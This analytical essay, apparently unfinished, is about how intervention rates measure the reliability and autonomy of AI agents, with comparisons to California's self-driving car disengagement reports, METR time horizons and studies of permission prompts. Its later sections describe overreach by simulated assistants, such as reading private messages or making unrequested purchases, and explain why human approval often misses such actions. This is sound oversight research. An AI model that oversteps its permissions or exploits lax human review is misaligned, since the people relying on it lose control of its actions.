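Suppose agents succeed in 80% of runs when people may help and in 60% when they may not, and people actually step in during half of the runs where they can. If the option of helping makes no difference until someone uses it, the average effect of stepping in is

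$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.50} = 0.40$$

In the runs where people intervene, their help therefore raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If people intervene just as often with next year's agent but their help adds only 10 points, the intervention rate alone would not show that most of their interventions have become unnecessary.

The user should write the instruction before learning whether help will be available, because someone who expects to be absent will write a more careful one. Without help, some tasks will fail that a person could have saved. This may be acceptable for a draft report, but not for a payment or a change to a live database. The riskiest work therefore has to stay out of the experiment, so the results don't apply to the tasks where help matters most.

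Replaying a run lets researchers withhold help without spoiling anyone's work. They restore the run to the moment before an intervention and let the agent continue several times with the person's message and several times without it. If the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 replays with the message and 11 of 20 without, the message raised the success rate by 35 percentage points. With so few replays, the margin of error is about 25 points either way.

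The agent service in *Scaling Managed Agents* already keeps part of what a replay needs, because it stores every event in a log outside the harness. A new copy of the harness can use the log to resume after a crash, and an agent can reread the events before a particular moment. A replay also needs a copy of the files as they were at that moment. Nobody can undo an email that the agent has sent or restore a website that has since changed.

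The course of the task after the restored moment is also uncertain, because the original user isn't there to respond to the agent's new actions. Researchers have to let the agent continue alone or use a simulated user, as *SWE-Together* does. Replays also start from interventions that took place, so they can show that a correction was unnecessary, but not that a needed one was missed.

### A reporting sheet for intervention rates

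Few companies will run all these experiments, but any company that publishes an intervention rate could publish the following information with it. The example entries describe an imaginary company's 1,000 runs in one month.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Which human actions count, and when counting starts and stops | Corrections and takeovers, from the first instruction until someone accepts the result; approvals listed separately |
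| Denominator | The unit of work, and how split or restarted tasks count | Runs; linked sessions and restarts of one task count as one run |
| Task mix | The share of each kind of task, its own rate, and the average at a fixed mix | 70% easy (0.8 interventions), 30% hard (5.1); average 2.1, or 2.95 at last quarter's 50/50 mix; difficulty judged from the instruction alone |
| Success | How many tasks succeeded, with and without help, and who judged them | 780 succeeded, 410 of them unaided; 130 failed; a reviewer checked a random 100 |
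| Abandoned runs | How many there were, and whether the average includes them | 90, all included |
| Human minutes | Time spent before, during and after the run | 24 per run: 7 on instructions, 9 during the run, 8 on review and repair |
| Permission settings | The share of runs in each mode, and any change of default | 60% automatic, 40% manual; no change since last quarter |
| Uncertainty | A range that allows for repeated runs by the same people | 1.7 to 2.6 interventions per run (95% interval), resampled by user; 60 users |

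## What disengagement counts taught about self-driving cars and robots

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of an intervention count. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules in 2014 that let companies test the cars on public roads with a driver ready to take over. For about a decade, companies had to report each year how often their test cars had disengaged and how far they had driven. In April 2026, the DMV ended this requirement because it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety.

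### What companies had to file

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". In a driverless car, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

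Each annual report covered December 1 to November 30. For every disengagement, the company gave the cause, the type of road and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. It also listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published this much detail about interventions in its agents' work.

Miles per disengagement became a public ranking of the companies. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) compiled the filings of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

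| Company | Cars | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 12,099 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 8,303 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 4,439 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 1,686 |

Some readers treated every disengagement as a failure. Automotive Testing Technology International said the reports that twenty companies had to file for 2017 listed "the number of times the robot technology failed". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that the reports showed the cars were not safe enough to operate without a human driver.

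### Why the ranking misled

By this measure, Waymo's cars were seven times as good as Zoox's. But Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where a mile probably contains more junctions, cyclists and double-parked vans than a mile of suburban road or freeway. The rules required companies to report the road type for each disengagement, but not for the miles driven, so nobody could use the filings to calculate a rate for city streets alone or work out how much of the sevenfold gap came from the cars and how much from the roads.

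The definition also left room for judgement. Suppose a car stops behind a parked van and the test driver takes over to steer around it. One company might report this as a failure, while another might decide that the car was safe and leave the event out. If drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and the company decides that safety required only 20 of the takeovers, it can report 5,000 miles per disengagement instead of 1,000.

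Even the regulator described the rule in two ways. The legal text covered only failures and takeovers required for safety, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed this broader reading would have reported more disengagements than one that followed the text.

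Safety drivers also differ in how soon they take over. One may do so as soon as a pedestrian steps towards the kerb, while another may wait to see whether the car brakes. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more disengagements and probably have fewer crashes. The ranking penalises this caution and gives companies a reason to discourage it.

A count also gives a harmless takeover the same weight as a dangerous failure. In October 2021, a Pony AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), small rounding errors had caused the shutdown. The shutdown counts as one disengagement, the same as a cautious driver taking over near a school.

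Finally, the reports covered only testing. Companies did not have to report disengagements during permitted commercial service, so the reports left out much of the driving that mattered most to the public. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles from the start of 2023 to September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

### Whether the cars improved

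A two-year total also hides changes over time. Hong and colleagues therefore treated disengagements as recurrent events, meaning events that can happen repeatedly to the same car. They modelled the rate for car $i$ on day $t$ as

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t)$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles, which can rise or fall over time. If the rate is 0.1 and a car drives 200 miles, the model predicts 0.02 disengagements that day.

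Waymo's estimated disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to about 0.05. The two companies were roughly level by November 2019, although Waymo was 46% ahead over the two years as a whole. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but this hundredfold improvement is doubtful because two cars with very low mileage accounted for all of its disengagements in the first 200 days.

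Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same filings using each company's monthly totals. They estimated that Waymo's rate fell by 2.1% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the Poisson model assumes, so they widened the margin of error. The resulting 95% range runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%, equivalent over two years to a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%.

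The improvements at Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%) remained statistically significant. This second analysis is coarser because it ignores differences between cars, though Hong and colleagues had found little difference between cars of the same company. Waymo may well have improved, but 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles were too few to establish it. Readers can't check whether a reported fall in interventions is statistically significant if the company leaves out the spread of its counts.

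### Simulating what the car would have done

A disengagement report doesn't show whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't taken over. Engineers can estimate this by rebuilding the scene in a simulation from the car's sensor recordings and letting the driving software continue without the takeover. If the simulated car hits a cyclist, the takeover probably prevented a crash, but if it brakes in time, the takeover was probably unnecessary.

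Simulating a drive without the human takeover resembles replaying a coding agent's run without the user's correction, and has a similar weakness. The cyclist in the recording reacted to a car that a person was steering. Engineers can make the simulated cyclist follow the recorded path, although a real one might have swerved, or use a model of how cyclists behave, which may be wrong. A car needs only a few seconds of simulation, so errors have less time to build up than in a coding task that continues for an hour.

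Simulation helps sort takeovers by severity, but it can distort the published rate if a company uses it to decide which takeovers to report. Suppose drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles and the simulation predicts a crash in two of those cases. If the company decides that safety required only those two takeovers, it can report 50,000 miles per disengagement instead of 2,000. Readers would then have to trust the company's simulator as well as its count, unless it published both figures.

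California's new rules close this loophole for the failures that companies still have to report. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes".

### What California requires now

The DMV formally proposed new rules in April 2025. Companies objected in their comments that test drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, so the count has little connection with safety. They also argued that reporting routine events would be a burden, and preferred measures limited to system failures and stranded cars. The DMV accepted these arguments and removed disengagement reports from the draft in December 2025.

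The companies had an interest in publishing less, but they were right in their main objection, that disengagement counts rise when drivers are careful and so are a poor measure of safety. The data could still have been useful to the public, since readers could have ignored the ranking and used the descriptions of individual events.

The DMV adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies now have to report five things.

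| Report | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Test cars with a driver |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person | Cars without a driver |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Test cars |
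| Collisions | Crashes that federal rules require companies to report | Test and commercial cars |
| Miles | Distance driven in autonomous mode | Test and commercial cars |

Companies must start reporting system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and test miles 120 days after the rules take effect. If that period started on the day of adoption, it ended on August 26, 2026. Companies file the system-failure and immobilisation reports monthly instead of once a year. Separate state requirements for robotaxi services remain in force, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

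The new reports still depend partly on judgement. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's speed and the test driver takes over. The company could argue that nothing malfunctioned because the software ran as designed. The DMV could reply that its definition includes degraded performance. Under the old rule, they would have argued about whether safety required the takeover.

Hard braking is easier to count consistently than disengagements because the car's instruments record it whatever the driver does. It can also reveal a hazard that a disengagement count would miss because nobody took over. But braking hard is sometimes the right thing to do, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the system is bad.

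### Remote assistance

A car with nobody in the driver's seat can still get human help. For example, if a fire engine partly blocks the street, the car can contact a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and suggests a way around. California's rules distinguish this person from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The assistant gives information, advice or a new goal, and the car keeps driving itself.

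The autonomous mode stays on throughout, so the exchange never counted as a disengagement. A similar exchange with a coding agent would count as an agent-initiated stop. If the advice gets the car moving, the exchange doesn't count as an immobilisation either. Companies must report what they tried before a person drove or retrieved a stranded car, so the new reports can show remote advice that failed, but not advice that worked.

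Operators have disclosed more about their staffing than about how often their cars need help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote assistance, including how often humans intervene. Markey's office (2026) said the investigation revealed "a stunning lack of transparency".

Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants are in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo says the assistants don't steer or drive the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team in the United States can move a stopped car.

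These figures give an upper limit on the human time per ride, but not the number of interventions. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week:

$$\frac{70 \times 168 \text{ hours}}{400{,}000 \text{ rides}} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes per ride}$$

If each request took 30 seconds and the assistants were always busy, they would answer about 3.5 requests per ride. If they were busy only 5% of the time, they would answer about one request for every six rides. Both rates fit the published staffing, so the request rate can't be inferred from it. The ratio of 43 cars to each assistant also doesn't show how many cars one person can handle when several need help at once.

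A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how quickly demand for human help can rise. The traffic lights went out, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not count as immobilisations under the new rules. A yearly average rate of assistance would also reveal little about such a night, when the cars needed help for the same reason at the same time.

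### A robot on an assembly line

Factory robots avoid some of the problems of comparing cars on different roads, because they can repeat one job thousands of times. The humanoid robot company Figure ran its Figure 02 model at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed three at a time on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines an intervention as a human having to pause or reset the robot, and sets a goal of zero per shift.

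Figure combined this goal with two others. The robot had to complete each cycle in 84 seconds and load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift. The speed target prevents the robot from avoiding interventions by working slowly, and the accuracy target prevents it from avoiding them by leaving mistakes uncorrected. But a ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles, so the robot could load parts incorrectly in four of them and still meet the accuracy target. If a worker straightened those parts without pausing the robot, the shift would also have zero interventions.

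Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 loaded parts, but not the number of interventions or how many shifts met the goal. Readers can therefore learn from the account how a company can define a useful measure, but not how reliable the robot was. Even if every shift had met the goal, 1,250 hours is only about 125 full shifts, so by the rule of three, up to 2.4% of shifts could still need an intervention.

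### Which lessons apply to software agents

California's reports were most useful as a list of events with dates and mileage, because outside statisticians could use it to correct the ranking and question the trend. A company that runs software agents could publish a similar log, with the type of each intervention, the agent's version and the amount of work done. Pan and colleagues recommend recording agent failures together with task-hours or tool calls, since it's impossible to calculate a rate from incidents alone.

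Another lesson is to keep counting when the form of help changes. As companies removed the driver from the car, people began to help by giving remote advice, which the disengagement count did not cover. Developers who stop approving each of an agent's actions may likewise answer more of its questions or correct more of its code in review, and a count limited to interruptions would miss both.

Other features of the driving record have no close equivalent in software. A test driver's job is to watch the road and the car continuously, so someone has normally supervised every mile without a disengagement. A coding agent may finish a run without intervention while its user is away. Companies must also report crashes, which gives regulators a separate record of harm. Companies reported 927 crashes to the federal government in the 12 months before June 2026. An agent's mistakes may go unrecorded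 unless someone reviews the work, so its intervention rate is harder to check against results.

The largest difference between self-driving cars and AI agents is the unit of work. A mile is the same length for every company, and a car can measure it without anyone deciding where it starts or ends. Miles per disengagement still misled people because some miles are much harder to drive than others. Tasks also vary in difficulty, and they have no fixed size. An agent might take a minute or a day to fix failing tests, and a company can count one project as a single task or as twenty. Tool calls and hours are easier to measure, but both change when an agent becomes more efficient.

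A driving-style intervention rate is best suited to repeated jobs. For an agent that reconciles the same kind of invoice every day, each invoice is a unit of work more like the robot's 84-second cycle than a software project. Rates stop being comparable when the job changes. BMW Group plans to use Figure's next robot to sequence parts in logistics, so its interventions per shift would not show whether it is better than the robot that loaded sheet metal.

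## What the rate says about an agent's autonomy

People use "autonomy" to mean what an agent could do alone, what people permit it to do alone, or what it does alone in use. An intervention rate measures only the last of these, although companies often present a fall in interventions as a gain in autonomy.

Suppose an accounts team gives an agent 100 invoices. The agent could process 70 of them correctly with no help, and the team's rules let it pay 50 without a signature. In practice it processes 30 correctly with no intervention, partly because staff step in on some invoices that they could have left alone. If $C$ is the share of tasks the agent could complete correctly alone and $P$ is the share it may finish without a required approval, the unaided success rate $U$ can't exceed either:

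$$U \le \min(C, P)$$

Here $U$ is 30%, $C$ is 70% and $P$ is 50%. Someone who knew only $U$ could not tell whether the agent's ability, the team's rules or the staff's habits limited it.

The agent's ability limits only its correct work. It could still pay all 50 permitted invoices without interruption and get 15 of them wrong.

### Five levels based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and divide it into five levels.

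| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is blocked, needs credentials or wants a consequential action approved |
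| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

Two agents with the same intervention rate can have different levels of autonomy. Suppose each writes a report on the economic effects of AI and needs two interventions. One agent asks for a database password and for approval of the format it has chosen, so its user is an approver (level 4). The other asks which research questions to pursue and which studies to read more closely, so its user is a consultant (level 3).

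A rate of zero is just as ambiguous. A level 5 agent always scores zero because its user can't intervene except by switching it off. A level 4 agent also scores zero on any task where it meets no obstacle, and so does a level 2 agent whose user chooses only to watch. To place an agent on the scale, a reader needs to know what each intervention was for and what other interventions the product allowed.

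Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with advice. It is a level 3 agent if the threshold is 90% and a level 4 agent if the threshold is 70%. The level therefore depends on the tester's choice of threshold as well as on the agent.

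Feng and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a difference of one level. An agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that can do so after a single approval.

### Scoring initiative and consultation

Trumpler and colleagues, who separate an agent's authority from its autonomy, replace the levels with a continuous score. Let $N$ be the number of tasks the agent carries out, $N_I$ the number it created itself while planning, and $N_C$ the number on which it consulted someone. The autonomy score is

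$$\mathrm{AS} = w_1\,\frac{N_I}{N} + w_2\left(1 - \frac{N_C}{N}\right)$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to 1. The first fraction is the initiative rate and the second is the consultation rate, which is close to an intervention rate.

The score can distinguish between agents that have the same intervention rate. Suppose a manager gives one purchasing agent 100 separate tasks, and it consults her on 10. She gives another agent five goals, from which it creates 95 more tasks, and it consults her on 10 of the 100, so both agents have a consultation rate of 10%. With equal weights, the first agent scores 0.45 and the second scores 0.93, because the second created most of its own tasks.

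But the score also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. If an agent receives five tasks, creates 15 more itself and consults someone on two, it scores 0.83. If it creates 95 for the same work and still consults on two, it scores 0.97, although it makes the same decisions.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another with delays. They varied the agents' instructions from level 1 to level 5 over 240 runs. An increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer. They found no statistically significant relationship for the factory or the wholesaler.

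These results fit the view that more autonomy doesn't mean better work. But they can't show whether consultation helps, because the simulated user approved every request and gave no advice.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents could do alone is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, and estimated the times for the rest. Agents then attempted each task about eight times without human help, and software scored the results. For each agent, the researchers fitted the curve

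$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

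Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

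Models are also improving on work that is hard to score, but they are weaker at it than at work that is easy to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human task times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

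### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than these horizons suggest. He estimated horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of agents, and compared them with METR horizons inferred from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

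Naam also estimated that the most capable models on September 1 had a METR horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

OpenAI's unaided success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to those two rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its time range on a logarithmic scale, gives the following horizons.

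| Success threshold | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon for OpenAI's agents is 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it barely grew in seven months. Their 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Whether the agents appear to be stagnating or improving quickly therefore depends on the threshold.

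The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. The 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours.

Very short horizons are hard to estimate for another reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If company tasks behave similarly, a small error in the success rate could change the estimated horizon from 12 minutes to 3 or 30.

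#### Different people, different tasks

Part of the gap may come from whose working time is estimated. On a set of METR's own coding issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same task would count as 5 to 18 times longer on METR's scale. That would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

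Another part comes from the users. Nobody can step in during METR's tests, but at OpenAI even an unneeded intervention keeps a task from counting as an unaided success. If a quarter of the tasks that OpenAI doesn't count as unaided successes would have succeeded without intervention, the 50% horizon in October would be about 6 hours instead of 2.2.

OpenAI's researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would slow the growth of the horizon. Some of their requests may also be unclear or impossible. If 20% of tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can exceed 80% success, however short the task. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum. The objection matters less at a 50% success threshold, where an agent would have to solve 62.5% of the possible tasks.

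But some of the gap is probably real. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Real research is often messy in these ways. Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which is evidence against a widening gap, though the models in that study are now old.

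#### Inferred horizons and Google's model card

The 133-fold gap depends heavily on the inferred METR horizon. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best public models have an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, which is 22 to 34 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Most of the difference between these ratios and 133 comes from using an extrapolation instead of METR's own measurements, not from how agents perform at OpenAI.

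Naam takes his Google figure from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The two companies' figures are close, at 9 and 12 minutes, but one supports the other only if both companies count approvals the same way, judge success by similar standards and estimate time for similar workers. Naam says Google is only starting to match the detail of OpenAI's data, so his figure for OpenAI deserves more weight.

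He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, whose agents may do better or worse. Outsiders can't get the missing data from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These checks don't undermine Naam's main point that a METR horizon is a poor guide to the length of task someone can hand over at work and expect back finished. His ratios are much less reliable. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data, but differences in whose time the researchers estimated could account for much of that gap.

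### Whether agents could handle more autonomy than they get

Anthropic's February 2026 post on agent autonomy argued that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In the invoice example, this would mean the agent could process 70 invoices correctly but is allowed to process only 30 alone.

Agents may already use all the autonomy they can handle, even though their turns are much shorter than their time horizons on benchmarks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes in early January. But the time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, whereas turn length is the agent's own running time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes.

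A 50% success rate is also a low standard for letting an agent work unsupervised. Suppose an approval takes 30 seconds and a wrong action takes ten hours to repair. If the person approving catches every wrong action, asking for approval saves time whenever more than one action in 1,200 is wrong. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time gets one action in 1,000 wrong, so asking would still save time, even though the agent could do nearly all the work alone.

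Other evidence is mixed. The 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that many approvals are unnecessary, unless people give them by reflex. But the early HiL-Bench results showed models guessing when they should have asked, so at least some agents took more autonomy than they could handle. The claim may well hold for routine edits but not for week-long research projects.

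An experiment on users' own tasks could show whether an agent has the right amount of autonomy for a given kind of work. A company would randomly assign similar tasks to the usual permission settings, looser ones, or stricter ones, and reviewers who didn't know the settings would check the finished work. If the looser settings led to no more errors, and the errors were no harder to repair, the agent could have handled more autonomy than it had. If the stricter settings led to fewer errors, people may already be giving the agent too much autonomy, which an experiment that only loosened the settings could miss.

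## What a low intervention rate says about oversight

An intervention rate depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and on how often people notice them. Suppose an agent makes $E$ errors in 100 tasks, people catch a share $d$ of those errors, and people also step in $N$ times when nothing is wrong. Then

$$I = E\,d + N \qquad\qquad M = E\,(1-d)$$

$I$ is the number of interventions and $M$ is the number of errors nobody catches. The formulas assume each intervention deals with one error. If the counting rule includes approvals, an approval of a harmless action belongs in $N$.

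In the first year of this example, the agent makes 40 errors and people catch 75% of them, with no needless interventions. In the second year, the number of interventions halves.

| | Errors | Share caught | Interventions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 |
| Second year, if the agent improved | 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |
| Second year, if people noticed less | 40 | 37.5% | 15 | 25 |

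The intervention count is 15 in both cases, but the number of errors left in the finished work halves in one and rises two and a half times in the other. The count would also be 15 if the agent had got worse and made 60 errors, with people catching 25% of them, but 45 errors would then be missed. If half of the first year's interventions had been needless, people could also have halved the count by dropping those, without changing the number of errors or misses.

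### Automation complacency

Improvements in an agent can also make people less likely to catch its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

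Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but they monitored it well when they had nothing else to do. Psychologists call such lapses "automation complacency". They are a concern for coding agents because developers often do other work while an agent runs.

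Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors and people catch 30 of them. If the agent improves and makes only 20, but people relax and catch only half, interventions fall from 30 to 10 and 10 errors still get through, as many as before.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Some of their evidence comes from tasks such as essay writing, so it doesn't show how much skill people lose by supervising agents.

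### How people respond to permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate is consistent with both good and poor oversight. If 7 of every 100 proposed actions are bad and users refuse exactly those, their oversight is perfect. If 14 are bad and users refuse only 7 of them, they approve the other 7, and the acceptance rate is still 93%.

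Surveys suggest that many people approve agents' actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for actions that used the internet or connected tools and 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among all developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, the share was 70%, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could make people both more likely to hear of problems and more casual about approving actions.

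Those figures are the developers' own estimates, and approving a harmless action without reading it does no damage. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured whether people stop actions that go too far. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

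| Permission design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Necessary actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| An AI model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 39.6% | – |

People who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the overreach, taking about eight seconds per decision. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of them allowed and many travellers might welcome. They approved 32% of the other six.

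Setting rules in advance cut the number of prompts by 39%, but people then blocked less overreach. The rules allowed little of it, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group when prompted. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

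Fatigue can't explain much of this, since the session lasted about 11 minutes. Some prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything.

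Even a clear prompt may leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, sending a spreadsheet to a supplier is harmless unless the agent pasted customer addresses into it ten steps earlier.

Over longer periods, fatigue probably matters more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, using a model of fatigue rather than tests on people, that asking a tired reviewer about more actions can make a system less safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them bad. If the harness sends the reviewer only the riskiest 20, which include eight of the bad ones, and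 she catches 90% of those, she stops about seven. If it sends her all 500 and her catch rate drops to 40%, she stops four.

### How many errors reviewers miss

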